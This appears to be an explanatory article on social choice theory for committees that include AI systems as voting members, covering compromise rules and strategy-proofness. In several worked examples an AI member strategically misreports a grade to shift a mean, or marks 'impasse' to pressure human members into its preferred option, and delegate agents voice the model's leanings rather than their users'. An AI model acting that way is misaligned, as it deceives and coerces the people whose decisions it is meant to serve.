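# How groups of people and AI systems reach compromise decisions

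## What changes when an AI system is a member of the group

Committees, juries, company boards and examination panels usually make decisions by talking and then using some procedure to turn the members' votes or grades into a result. Social choice theory, the field that studies these procedures, dates from the eighteenth century, when Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival methods of combining people's votes. Some groups now also let an AI system vote or grade, and it is not obvious that results about human voters still apply.

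In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) set up a committee of two English teachers and an AI system named AESER. Each member read three school essays and ranked them. The members then shared their rankings, questioned one another for up to 15 minutes and voted. Their votes counted equally, so an essay that two of the three put first came first. A trained neural network produced AESER's scores, but a hidden operator chose when it would ask or answer a question, because the speech technology of the time could not follow a live discussion. Outside the laboratory, AI systems rarely have a vote. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers knows of company boards that have given an AI system a vote but calls this "very uncommon". Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI system with a vote on its own board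 in *First in the Region* (2025).

### Members, advisers, moderators and delegates

An *AI member* is an AI system whose own vote, ranking or grade counts in the group's decision. If changing only the system's output could change the result while every person's vote stayed the same, the system is either a member or somebody's delegate. Otherwise, it has only influenced the people or their options, however strongly.

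An AI system is an *adviser* when it recommends and a person decides. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three, swapping coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one version, an AI system suggested a trade, which the player could take, alter or ignore. In another, players could hand over their turn to the system. Both versions used the same language model. Groups gained significantly more in total only when players could hand over their turns, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to players editing good suggestions back towards ordinary human trades. So an AI system's role in the procedure can matter even when its ability stays the same, at least in one stylised game. More players preferred the adviser (44%) than the version that acted alone (19%). *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that small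 panels of AI advisers made people more accurate than a single adviser did, and that larger panels brought no further benefit. A person still made the decision throughout, so adding advisers did not make them members of the group.

A *moderator* drafts a common text for the members to accept, criticise or reject. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, the Habermas Machine. Each person writes an opinion. One language model drafts a batch of possible group statements, a second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The people then judge and criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. The system has a lot of influence, because its predictions determine which few statements people see, but it has no vote on them. Users seem to distinguish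 this role from membership. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a mediating chatbot used in four student teams of three. The students called it a "secretary" or a "moderator", not a team member, and they doubted that it could stay neutral if it began to advise or take sides.

A *delegate* votes on behalf of an absent person. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built and studied Habermolt, a public platform where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions and ranks statements for the user. They stipulate that the agents have no views of their own, so a delegate's ranking can be checked against how the user would have ranked the statements. An AI member's grade can't be checked this way because it doesn't represent anyone else's.

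In practice, a delegate can start to act like a member of the group. Low and colleagues compared opinions from the same debate by cosine similarity, a measure on which higher values mean more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the language model's leanings instead of the user's. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the suspicion is right, AI agents on such a platform are acting as members although nobody appointed them to that role.

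Terminology varies. Zheng and colleagues cite a scheme by the legal scholar Martin Petrin in which "advisory AI" *shares* the right to decide with humans, which makes it an AI member in the sense used here. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a borderline design in which a person and an AI system decide independently. Their decision stands if they agree, but no decision passes without the approval of at least one human. The AI system's answer can still change the result, so it counts as a member, though it can never prevail alone. The same is true of the AI system in AESER, because any two of the three votes include a teacher's.

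### Reports, rules and compromises

Suppose three flatmates share one thermostat. They want 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and each writes a number on a slip of paper.

A *report* is the vote, ranking or grade that a member submits, here the number on the slip. It may differ from what the member believes or wants. The *decision rule* is the fixed procedure that turns the reports into one outcome, here "set the thermostat to the average of the slips". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a rule for a vote between two options as a function $f$ that assigns a decision $v = f(v_1, \ldots, v_n)$ to every possible combination of votes, where $v_i$ is member $i$'s vote.

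On this definition, a rule belongs to a fixed set of members, so majority rule among two people is a different rule from majority rule among three. Under majority rule, two people who disagree on a yes-or-no question are tied. If an AI system joins with a third vote, it decides every such question on which they disagree, although the bylaws still specify "majority rule".

A *compromise* is an outcome that members accept even though it is not everyone's first choice. If the flatmates settle on 20 degrees, two of them have compromised. *Consensus* means that every member agrees to the outcome. The flatmates reach consensus if all three agree to 20 degrees, and they do so without compromise if all three wanted 20 from the start. Writers on AI use "consensus" more loosely. On Habermolt, the "consensus statement" is the one that wins a vote based on the agents' rankings, and some agents may have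 ranked it low.

*Manipulation* is submitting a false report to get an outcome one prefers. If the three flatmates honestly write 18, 20 and 22, the average is 20. If the one who wants 22 writes 28 instead, the average rises to 22. The others see only the slip, so they cannot tell whether that flatmate is lying or very cold.

### Settling interests and pooling judgements

The flatmates have conflicting interests, and no temperature for the flat is correct. A good rule treats them fairly and leaves each of them able to live with the result. A jury decides whether the defendant did it, which has a correct answer, so a good rule for a jury usually gets that answer right. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls work on the first kind of decision "subjective" social choice and work on the second kind "objective", because the second kind measures a rule against an underlying truth.

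How can a vote find a truth? Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, treats each vote as a noisy perception of a correct outcome and asks which outcome makes the observed votes most probable. The two-option case takes a few lines. Let $n$ members vote independently, each with the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right, and let $k$ of them vote yes. If yes is correct, these votes had probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. If no is correct, they had probability $p^{n-k}(1-p)^k$. Dividing one by the other gives

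$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n}$$

which exceeds 1 exactly when more than half the members voted yes. The majority's answer is therefore the better bet. With more options the picture is less tidy: Conitzer shows that only some of the common voting rules are the best estimate under any model of independent noise. Drop the requirement of independence and *every* rule is the best estimate under some model, so the claim that a rule tracks the truth means little until somebody says how the members go wrong.

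A rule that does well at one task can do badly at the other. If honest graders make independent errors that centre on zero, averaging cancels much of the error, and a grade far from the rest carries information. In the flat, the average's sensitivity to far-off numbers created the incentive to write 28. The median rule, which picks the middle report, removes that incentive by ignoring how far out the other reports lie, but this also discards information that honest graders would have supplied. Rankings have the same problem. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings, and under a standard model of noise this is the best estimate of the true ranking. Yet *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) points out that nothing in the model stops one voter, or a few colluding voters, from drastically changing the outcome by voting strategically.

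The two tasks also differ in how much weight each vote should get. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that accepts every combination of votes, treats the voters alike, treats the options alike, and responds to a change of vote in the direction of the change. Unequal weights break the equal treatment of voters. This is a serious objection when members' interests conflict, because a flatmate who reads thermometers well has no greater claim to choose the temperature. It may not be an objection when the group is judging a fact, since a more accurate member plausibly deserves more weight. The case for giving an AI system a vote on a factual question can therefore rest on its accuracy, which people can measure. Accuracy does not justify a vote in a conflict of interests, where somebody has to say whose interests the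 system's vote represents. If it represents a particular person's interests, the system is that person's delegate.

Grading mixes judgement with preference. A grade is supposed to be a judgement of quality, but there is no answer key, and a teacher who cares more about style than organisation is partly expressing a preference. A teacher with a favourite pupil in the competition also has a personal stake in the result.

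### What sets an AI member apart

An AI member is software, so an organiser may be able to add three more simply by running the same program three more times, whereas adding three human members means finding three people. If all members have equal votes, whoever decides the number of runs also decides the AI members' share of the vote. May's theorem does not prevent this, because it requires equal treatment of everyone on the list of voters but does not specify who goes on the list.

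Copies of an AI system tend to give similar reports, and systems from different makers may too. Some Habermolt users ran their own agents, presumably on a wider range of language models, but those agents' opinions were as similar to one another (0.747) as those of the platform's own agents. This is only a hint about error correlation, the degree to which members are wrong on the same cases, because agents can use similar wording without making the same mistakes. People's errors are also correlated, because they read the same books and talk before they vote. Condorcet showed that a large jury is almost surely right if its members are independent and better than chance. The result still holds with some dependence between votes, but how much it allows depends on the pattern of that dependence.

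An AI member's aims come from its training and instructions. AESER learned to score from essays already marked for content, organisation, style and convention, so its idea of a good essay came from whoever marked them. Zheng and colleagues also changed its tone after participants in a pilot study found it "very aggressive", making it speak with uncertainty whenever the scoring model had low confidence. The worry about manipulation by a human member concerns what that person wants, but with an AI member it extends to everyone who could have shaped the training or written the instructions, including people outside the group.

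An AI member also bears no legal liability. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law or vouch that it is fit to sit on a board. Mondaq's *Board Oversight In The Age Of AI* takes a similar view of Delaware law. Directors there may rely on reports from officers and outside experts, but an AI system is not a "person" who can assume legal responsibility, so directors have to rely on the people who check its output. Davison (2026) writes in *AI in the boardroom* that directors in South Africa who adopt an AI model's output as their own decision risk losing the legal protection for business judgements. These are practitioners' readings of the law, not court rulings. If they are right, when AESER and one teacher outvote the other teacher, the teacher who sided with AESER is the only member of the majority who can answer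 for the result.

### A panel of five

An invented panel makes it easier to compare rules. Ana, Ben and Chen grade a student's project 60, 65 and 70 out of 100. Two AI members grade it 80 and 82.

Every AI grade is higher than every human grade, and nobody can tell why from the grades alone. The AI members may have noticed a merit that the people missed. They may be copies that share a tendency to grade high, or their operator may have asked for generous marks. Ana might be marking down a rival's student. The group applies the same decision rule in all these cases, even though the right grade depends on which explanation is true.

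### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof shows what follows from stated assumptions. May's theorem applies to any voters, human or not, but it doesn't show that a real panel meets its conditions. In a model, researchers assign numbers to the assumptions, such as how accurate the members are and how often they err together, and calculate what the group gains or loses. The result depends on how accurate those numbers are. In a test, an AI system casts votes or grades work under controlled conditions. This measures the system's behaviour but not how people behave alongside it.

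In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points, where any two players could close a deal. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every move. In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round, and they earned less even in deals that all three players accepted. Because every player was human, the experiment can attribute the gap to how people treat a player they think is an AI system, but it cannot show how a real AI system would bargain.

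Observations of AI systems in use involve real systems and real stakes, but usually have no comparison group. A company's announcement can show that it gave an AI system a seat, but seldom what the system's vote changed. Zheng and colleagues suspect that some of the early announcements were mostly marketing.

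## Rules designed to find a compromise

Suppose the panel of Ana, Ben, Chen and two AI members has to award a prize to one of three projects. The three people all rank them A, B, C, and both AI members rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins by three votes to two, although two members like it least. Every member ranks B second. Economists and operations researchers have designed several rules to find options like B. The rules differ in how much they make members concede and in how they measure those concessions.

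### Going down the rankings together

Brams and Kilgour (2001), in *Fallback Bargaining*, describe a procedure in which each member ranks the options and at first accepts only their top choice. In each further round, every member also accepts their next choice, until all of them accept the same option. On the panel, A starts with three acceptances and C with two. In the second round, all five members accept B, so B wins.

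Fallback bargaining can therefore pass over a majority's first choice, but it makes the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible, measured by rank. A and C would each leave somebody with their last choice, whereas B gives everyone their second choice. Two members never have to go more than one step past the halfway point of their rankings, because two lists that each contain more than half the options must have at least one in common. Larger groups have no such guarantee. Merlin, Özkal Sanver and Sanver (2018) point out in *Compromise Rules Revisited* that if every option is somebody's last choice, the members go all the way down their rankings and every option qualifies.

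Chen, who prefers A to B, can exploit this by falsely reporting the ranking A, C, B. After two rounds, B then has only four acceptances, and A and C have three each. In round three, all three projects have five, so the group needs a tie-break. If the tie goes to the project with the most first-place rankings, A wins.

If the tie instead goes to the project with the fewest last places, B still wins, because it has one and the others have two each, so Chen gains nothing by lying. If Ben tries the same trick at the same time, B and A have two last places each and C has one, so C wins, although Chen and Ben both truly rank it last. Brams and Kilgour think the risk of a mutually worst outcome may well deter bargainers from lying, especially when they know little about each other's rankings. The deterrent may be weaker on a mixed panel, because anyone who can run the AI members' model beforehand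 can find out roughly how it will rank the projects. No tie-break removes the problem entirely. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that picks a single winner, and allows at least three options to win, either rewards some false report or makes one member a dictator.

### Stopping at a majority

The economist Murat Sertel proposed the *majoritarian compromise* in 1986. Members go down their rankings in the same way but stop as soon as a majority accepts an option. If several options reach a majority in the same round, the one accepted by the most members wins. On the panel, three of the five members accept A in round one, so A wins.

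Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, give a definition that covers both rules. Let $q$ be the number of members who must accept an option. The rule picks the option $x$ with the smallest value of

$$r_q(x) = \min\{\,r : \text{at least } q \text{ members rank } x \text{ among their top } r\,\}$$

Setting the quota $q$ to the whole group gives fallback bargaining, and setting it to half the group, rounded up, gives the majoritarian compromise. The choice of $q$ can change the winner even when the members' rankings stay the same. Merlin and colleagues give an example with ten voters. Four rank the options a, b, c, d; three rank them b, c, d, a; two rank them c, d, a, b; and one ranks them d, a, b, c. Option a wins with a quota of four, b with a quota of seven, and c with a quota of nine. With a quota of ten, all four options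 tie.

Yilmaz and Sertel (1999), in *The majoritarian compromise is majoritarian-optimal and subgame-perfect implementable*, prove that this rule never picks the last choice of a strict majority and always picks an option that a majority ranks in the top half. It gives a minority no such protection. The rule makes members willing to accept lower-ranked options but doesn't ensure that everyone has to. On the panel, the three people give up nothing and the AI members get their last choice, which is hardly a compromise in the ordinary sense.

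The two quotas also respond differently to copies. If the organiser adds two more runs of the same AI system, four of the seven members rank C first, and the majoritarian compromise switches from A to C. Fallback bargaining still picks B, because under unanimity the result depends on which rankings occur in the group, and the number of members who hold each one matters only if ties are broken by first places. This protects the people from being outvoted by copies, but it also gives a lone member great power. If a hundred people rank the projects A, B, C and one AI member ranks them C, B, A, fallback bargaining still picks B.

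Frank and Peters put a figure on this kind of loss. They treat members and options as points in a space, where the distance from a member to the winning option is that member's cost. The rule sees only the rankings, so it can miss the option with the lowest total cost. They prove that the majoritarian compromise never picks an option whose total cost is more than 5 times the lowest possible. For comparison, no rule that works from rankings alone, without using chance, can guarantee better than 3 times. When the quota is a fraction $k$ of the group, the bound is

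$$\max\left(\frac{2-k}{k},\ \frac{3-k}{1-k}\right)$$

which grows quickly as $k$ approaches 1. For unanimity among $n$ members, the best bound their theorem yields is $2n+1$: 11 for the panel of five and 201 for a group of a hundred. These are worst cases, and they assume honest rankings. An ordinary group may lose far less.

Honest rankings may not be necessary if the group votes in stages. Yilmaz and Sertel prove that a designer can construct a game of successive moves in which self-interested members arrive at the majoritarian compromise, provided they reason backwards from the last move. Nunez, Coelho and colleagues (2025) study staged procedures for appointing arbitrators and judges in *Fairness vs. Simplicity in Appointment Rules*, and warn that decision makers often fail to reason this way. A group that adopts such a game may therefore not reach the majoritarian compromise in practice.

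### Sharing the loss equally

Equal-loss rules are based on how much each member gives up, measured here as the number of steps from that member's first choice down to the winner. If A wins, the five losses are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. If C wins, they are 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0. If B wins, everyone loses one step, so an equal-loss rule picks B.

Equalising losses does not guarantee a good compromise. If the panel had a fourth project that everyone ranked last, choosing it would leave every member three steps below their first choice, which is just as equal. Designers can exclude such cases by considering only *Pareto-optimal* options, those that no other option beats in every member's ranking. Even among these, the option with the most equal losses can fall in the lower half of someone's ranking. Suppose Ana and one AI member choose among eight projects. One project is Ana's first choice and the AI member's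 fourth, with losses of 0 and 3. Another is Ana's fifth choice and the AI member's third, with losses of 4 and 2. The second project's losses are closer together, but they add up to twice as much, and fifth place is in the lower half of Ana's ranking. *Two principles for two-person social choice* (2025) proves that one version of equal loss is incompatible with keeping the winner in the upper half of both rankings. A rule can avoid this conflict by first discarding every option that is not in both upper halves, then equalising losses among the rest.

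Steps in a ranking are a crude measure, since Ana may care a lot about the step from A to B and hardly at all about the step from B to C. In bargaining theory, each party instead puts a number on every outcome. Under the equal-loss solution, which Chun proposed in 1988, both parties give up the same amount from the best they could have hoped for. *Axiomatizations of the equal-loss and weighted equal-loss bargaining solutions* (2017) derives this solution from four conditions, one of which is that the rule treats the parties symmetrically. Replacing symmetry with a condition about each party's gain from agreeing gives a weighted version. A group that thinks an AI member's loss matters less than a person's would want the weighted version, and would then have to agree on a weight.

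### Distance from an ideal point

*Compromise programming* starts from an ideal outcome in which every member gets a first choice. This is usually impossible, so the method picks the available option nearest to it. Engineers developed the method for conflicting criteria, such as the cost and safety of a dam, but it works in the same way if each member of a group takes the place of a criterion. Let $f_i(x)$ be the value member $i$ puts on option $x$, $f_i^*$ the value of that member's best option, $f_i^-$ the value of the worst, and $w_i$ the member's weight. The distance is

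$$L_p(x) = \left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( w_i\, \frac{f_i^* - f_i(x)}{f_i^* - f_i^-} \right)^{p} \right]^{1/p}$$

The fraction is 0 when member $i$ gets their first choice and 1 when they get their last. The exponent $p$ sets how heavily large individual losses count. At $p = 1$ the formula adds up everyone's losses, and as $p$ grows the result depends more and more on the largest loss.

If every panel member has a weight of 1 and a second choice counts as half a loss, the distances at $p = 1$ are 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 3 for C, so A wins. At $p = 2$ they are about 1.41, 1.12 and 1.73, so B wins. The winner changes at $p \approx 1.32$, and nobody on the panel would have an opinion about whether $p$ should be above or below that value. Counting a second choice as half a loss is also an assumption. If a second choice were nine-tenths as bad as a last choice, A would win at $p = 2$ as well.

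Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, compare two methods that grew out of this idea. One of them, VIKOR, uses both extremes. It calculates the sum of the losses, $S$, and the largest single loss, $R$, for each option, and then blends them:

$$Q(x) = v\,\frac{S(x) - S^*}{S^- - S^*} + (1-v)\,\frac{R(x) - R^*}{R^- - R^*}$$

Here $S^*$ and $R^*$ are the lowest values among the options, $S^-$ and $R^-$ are the highest, and the option with the lowest $Q$ ranks first. Opricovic and Tzeng describe the aim as the most "group utility" for the majority and the least regret for the opponent. With $v = 0.5$, B scores 0.25, A scores 0.5 and C scores 1. A overtakes B once $v$ exceeds two-thirds, so whoever sets $v$ decides between A and B. On a mixed panel, that person also decides whether the AI members count as an opponent to be protected.

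Group decision methods can disagree on real data as well as in small invented examples. *Evaluation of group decision making based on group preferences* (Wu, Xu and Kou, 2020) applied eight methods to financial data on 12 commercial banks and seven oil companies, then built a further model to reconcile the conflicting rankings. Such a model can produce a single answer, but the choice of model also needs to be justified.

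### Widening what members permit, or spreading the swaps

Asa, Kato and Mine (2022), in *Composite Consensus-Building Process*, combine two calculations with discussion, so that a group that rejects one proposal gets another.

The first calculation is *permissible meeting analysis*. Each member ranks the options and marks how far down the list is still acceptable. If an option falls within everyone's range, the software proposes it. Otherwise, the software proposes the option that everyone could accept after widening their ranges by the fewest steps in total. Suppose each member of the panel accepts only their first choice. A requires the two AI members to widen their ranges by two steps each, for a total of four. B requires one step from each of the five members, for a total of five, and C requires two steps from each of the three people, for a total of six. The software therefore proposes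 A.

The result depends heavily on the ranges that members mark. If everyone permits two projects, B is acceptable to all and wins without widening. If the AI members permit two projects but all three people claim to permit only A, then A takes two steps and B takes three, so A wins again. Members can therefore influence the result by misreporting their ranges as well as their rankings.

Asa and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation favours majorities, because the smallest total can fall entirely on a few members. If the group rejects the proposal, the software uses *compromise choice exploration*. For every possible order of the options, it counts the swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn each member's ranking into that order. An order's score is the mean number of swaps plus the standard deviation, so a low score means that members move little and by similar amounts. The new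 proposal is the top option in the order with the lowest score. The scores for the panel's six possible orders are as follows.

| Common order | Swaps for each person | Swaps for each AI member | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.47 | 2.67 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 1.89 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 1.89 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 2.09 |
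| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 2.09 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.47 | 3.27 |

B, A, C ties with A, C, B, so the proposal could be either B or A. Asa and colleagues suggest giving the standard deviation more weight when fairness matters more, but these two orders have the same mean and standard deviation, so that would not break the tie. The tie arises because a swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as a swap at the top. A, C, B puts B last, although no member did. For ties, Asa and colleagues advise taking an option that the other calculation singles out. Here that would be A, if the panel began by permitting only first choices. The majority's favourite would then win through the calculation whose bias the search was supposed to correct.

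If the group rejects this proposal too, the members write a new option that combines parts of the leading ones. This step may be the most useful, since all the other rules in this section only let the group choose from a fixed list.

Asa and colleagues tried both calculations on five people who discussed seven policies for nuclear power in Japan. Both picked the policy of building no new plants but allowing restarts until other sources are ready. All five people had accepted this policy from the start, so there was no conflict to resolve. Asa and colleagues then invented rankings that did conflict. Widening the ranges picked an end to nuclear power by 2030, which none of the five imaginary members ranked above third. The search for a common order picked the restart policy again and put the 2030 exit last of the seven, so the two calculations can disagree widely. The trial did not show whether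 a divided group would accept either result.

### Conceding in rounds

In a *monotone concession protocol*, the parties exchange offers, whereas the rules so far calculate an outcome from a single set of reports. In each round, a party must either repeat its last offer or make one the other side prefers. The exchange ends when one side's offer satisfies the other, or when neither side concedes and the talks fail. Sadji (2018), in *Un protocole de negociation pour les systemes d'aide a la decision*, builds a protocol of this kind into software for group decisions, where a mediator works with agents that represent the decision makers and their rankings. These agents are delegates, but an AI member could follow the same steps on its own behalf.

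Fallback bargaining makes everyone concede at the same speed. In a concession protocol the speed is up to the parties, and a party can gain by waiting. One answer, which goes back to the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, is that the party with more to lose from failure should move next. For each party one calculates

$$Z_i = \frac{u_i(\text{own offer}) - u_i(\text{other's offer})}{u_i(\text{own offer}) - u_i(\text{no deal})}$$

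where $u_i$ is the value party $i$ puts on an outcome, and the party with the lower $Z_i$ concedes. Suppose Ana offers A and an AI member offers C, and failure is worth 0 to both. Ana values A at 10 and C at 4, so her figure is 0.6. If the AI member's settings give C a value of 10 and A a value of 8, its figure is 0.2 and it has to move.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) proposes a shorter exchange in which two parties offer each other sets of options, with one counteroffer allowed. Offering a set limits greed in a way that a single offer does not, because the party that proposes it must accept whichever option the other side picks.

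### Paying members to move

*Minimum-cost consensus* models suit grades better than rankings. They treat a change of opinion as something with a price and look for the cheapest way to bring the members together. If member $i$ starts at grade $x_i$ and each mark of movement costs $c_i$, the model picks the group grade $o$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i} c_i \max\left(0,\ |x_i - o| - \varepsilon\right)$$

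where $\varepsilon$ is the gap that members will tolerate between their own final grade and the group's. In the earlier grading example, Ana, Ben and Chen gave a project 60, 65 and 70, and the AI members gave it 80 and 82. If every mark costs 1 and the group tolerates no gap, the cheapest grade is the median, 70, at a total cost of 37. A tolerance of 5 marks brings the cost down to 17 and makes every grade from 70 to 75 equally cheap.

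The costs can represent anything that makes a member reluctant to move, such as pride, time, payment, or the risk of defending a grade in public. In a group of people, a moderator might estimate these costs or ask members what they are. Asking gives members a reason to exaggerate, because a member with a higher cost moves less.

### What an AI member gives up

All these rules count an AI member's movement as a sacrifice, but it is hard to say what an AI member sacrifices if it has no stake in the result. The cost assigned to that movement can change the outcome. Suppose that, in the grading example, each person's cost stays at 1 per mark, no gap is tolerated, and each AI member's cost is $c$. The grade with the lowest total cost is then 65, the median of the three people's grades, if $c$ is below 0.5. It is 70 if $c$ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and 80 if $c$ is above 1.5. Setting $c$ to zero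 because software loses nothing by giving way therefore removes the AI members' influence, although they formally remain on the panel. If $c$ is set to 1 because all members are equal, a change in a program's output counts the same as Ana changing her mind.

Concession protocols have the same problem, but worse. An AI member that is indifferent between A and C has a $Z_i$ of zero and gives way to anyone who has a preference. But if failed talks would be almost as good for the AI member as its own offer, and better than Ana's offer, its $Z_i$ is above 1. Ana's stays below 1 as long as she would rather accept C than have no deal, so she has to concede first, and the AI member can hold out until she offers something it prefers to failure. Both AI members could be described as having nothing to lose, but the values someone has set for them determine whether they give way at once or can wait.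 Testing is needed to find out how AI systems actually shift during a discussion.

Stubbornness can also benefit a member under fallback bargaining. Brams and Kilgour let members mark "impasse" in their rankings to show that they would prefer no agreement to any option below the mark. Suppose one AI member marks it directly below C, while everyone else would rather fund any project than none. B no longer has everyone's acceptance in round two, and in round three the people accept C, the only project on all five lists. A person who tried this would risk getting no result. If an AI member runs no such risk, its threat is more believable, and the people's only defence is to mark impasse above C themselves, which leaves the group with no winning project.

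One way to resolve this is to ask who loses when an AI member gives way. If the AI is a delegate, the absent person it represents loses. If it has judged the projects well and the group ignores it, the applicant who deserved the prize loses. In that case, "cost" is a misleading name for what should be a measure of the AI's accuracy.

The case for B is also weaker if the rankings are judgements of quality. B is attractive because no member ranks it last, which matters when members have interests to protect. If all five rankings are independent and equally accurate judgements of quality, the Kemeny rule picks A, B, C, the order with the lowest mean in the table of swaps. B would be a better estimate of the best project only under an unusual assumption, such as that judges often fail to put the best project first but almost never put it last.

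## Proofs about which rules reward a false report

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no tie-break can make fallback bargaining safe from false rankings. Gibbard (1973) published the first proof in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite published the second in 1975. The theorem's exact conditions show which rules it does not cover.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

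A rule is *strategy-proof* if no single member can gain by a false report, whatever the other members report. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the theorem for rules that use members' rankings of three or more options to pick exactly one winner. If every option wins under at least one combination of rankings, such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular member's first choice always wins.

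The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* uses blocking groups, which are groups of members who can stop any option from winning by all ranking some other option above it. If a rule is strategy-proof and lets every option win, then whenever the members split into two camps, exactly one camp can block, and the members common to two blocking groups can also block. If the number of members is finite, narrowing down the blocking groups in this way eventually leaves a single member, who is the dictator.

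A rule can be strategy-proof if it fails one of the theorem's conditions. With only two options, majority rule is strategy-proof, because voting for the option one likes less can only help that option. A rule that ignores all reports and always gives the prize to A is also strategy-proof, but B and C can never win. Gibbard's result covers only rules that leave nothing to chance, and drawing one member's ballot at random gives nobody a reason to lie. The theorem also requires the rule to accept every possible ranking, which is the condition a grading panel can most plausibly give up.

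The theorem guarantees that some member can gain by lying in some situation, but not that such situations are common. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that if a rule for three options is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners, a random voter gains from a random false report with "non-negligible probability". That phrase is technical, and the probability may still be small on a real panel.

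These results apply whether the members are humans or AI systems. An AI member has preferences in the theorem's sense if its reports serve some ranking of the outcomes, no matter who gave it that ranking. *Barriers to manipulation in voting* uses "manipulation" as a purely technical term that doesn't imply bad intent.

### Why the median rule is strategy-proof

Grades lie on a scale, which makes some rankings implausible. A member has *single-peaked* preferences if they have one ideal point on the scale and like outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. Only four of the six ways to rank the grades 60, 70 and 80 are single-peaked, because nobody with a single peak ranks 70 last. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, point out that the idea also works for verbal scales such as "Great, Good, Average,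 Poor, Terrible". The definition doesn't require members to compare distances on opposite sides of their peak. Ana, whose ideal grade is 60, must prefer 65 to 70, but she may rank 50 and 65 in either order.

Even when preferences are single-peaked, some rules reward a false report, and taking the mean is one of them. On the panel of five, the honest grades are 60, 65, 70, 80 and 82, with a mean of 71.4. If the AI member at 82 reports 100, the mean rises to 75, which is closer to the grade it wants. LeGrand and Cytron, in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, give a formula for the best lie. If a group of $n$ takes the mean and a member wants the result $r$, that member should report $nr$ minus the sum of the other reports, or the nearest grade the scale allows. For the AI member, the formula gives 135, so it should report 100, the highest grade allowed. LeGrand and Cytron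 found the same incentive in critics' ratings of the film *Videodrome*, where a critic who wanted a mean of 0.88 could raise it from 0.716 to 0.74 by giving the film full marks.

The median of the panel's honest grades is 70, and it stays at 70 if the AI member reports 100. A short proof shows that no member of any such panel can gain by lying.

Suppose there are $n = 2k+1$ members. Let $p$ be one member's ideal grade, and let $m$ be the median when that member reports $p$. The other members' reports stay fixed, whether or not they are honest.

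1. If $p = m$, the member already has the ideal outcome and cannot improve on it.
2. If $p < m$, at least $k+1$ reports are equal to $m$ or higher, and none of them belongs to this member. They stay where they are whatever the member reports. A majority of the reports therefore remains at $m$ or above, so the median cannot fall below $m$. The member can only leave it alone or push it up, and every grade above $m$ is further from $p$ on the same side, so it is worse.
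3. If $p > m$, the same argument works in reverse. At least $k+1$ reports by other members are equal to $m$ or lower, so the median cannot rise above $m$.

On the panel, the AI member at 82 cannot raise the median above 70 because three of the five reports, those from Ana, Ben and Chen, are 70 or below. Ana cannot lower it because the reports from Chen and the two AI members are 70 or above. The proof holds whatever the others report, so a member doesn't have to guess what they will do or trust them to be honest.

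This protection has drawbacks. In *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013) study a standard model in which members have private preferences and cannot pay one another. They prove that an efficient strategy-proof rule in this model must ignore how strongly members care and how they rank the options below their first choice. Ana may be nearly indifferent between 60 and 70 while an AI member's settings make every mark matter, but the median treats them alike. The median can also disregard a large minority. LeGrand and Cytron give the example of five ratings of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4.

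### Moulin's phantom votes

Other rules besides the plain median are strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed how to find them. A designer adds *phantom votes*, which are fixed reports that belong to no member, and then takes the median of all the reports. The proof above still works because phantom votes affect a member in the same way as other members' reports that never change.

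With five members and four phantoms, the median is the fifth of nine votes. The position of the phantoms determines the result:

| Phantom votes | All nine votes in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 60, 65, **70**, 80, 82, 100, 100 | 70 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50, **60**, 65, 70, 80, 82 | 60 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 20, 40, 60, 60, **65**, 70, 80, 80, 82 | 65 |

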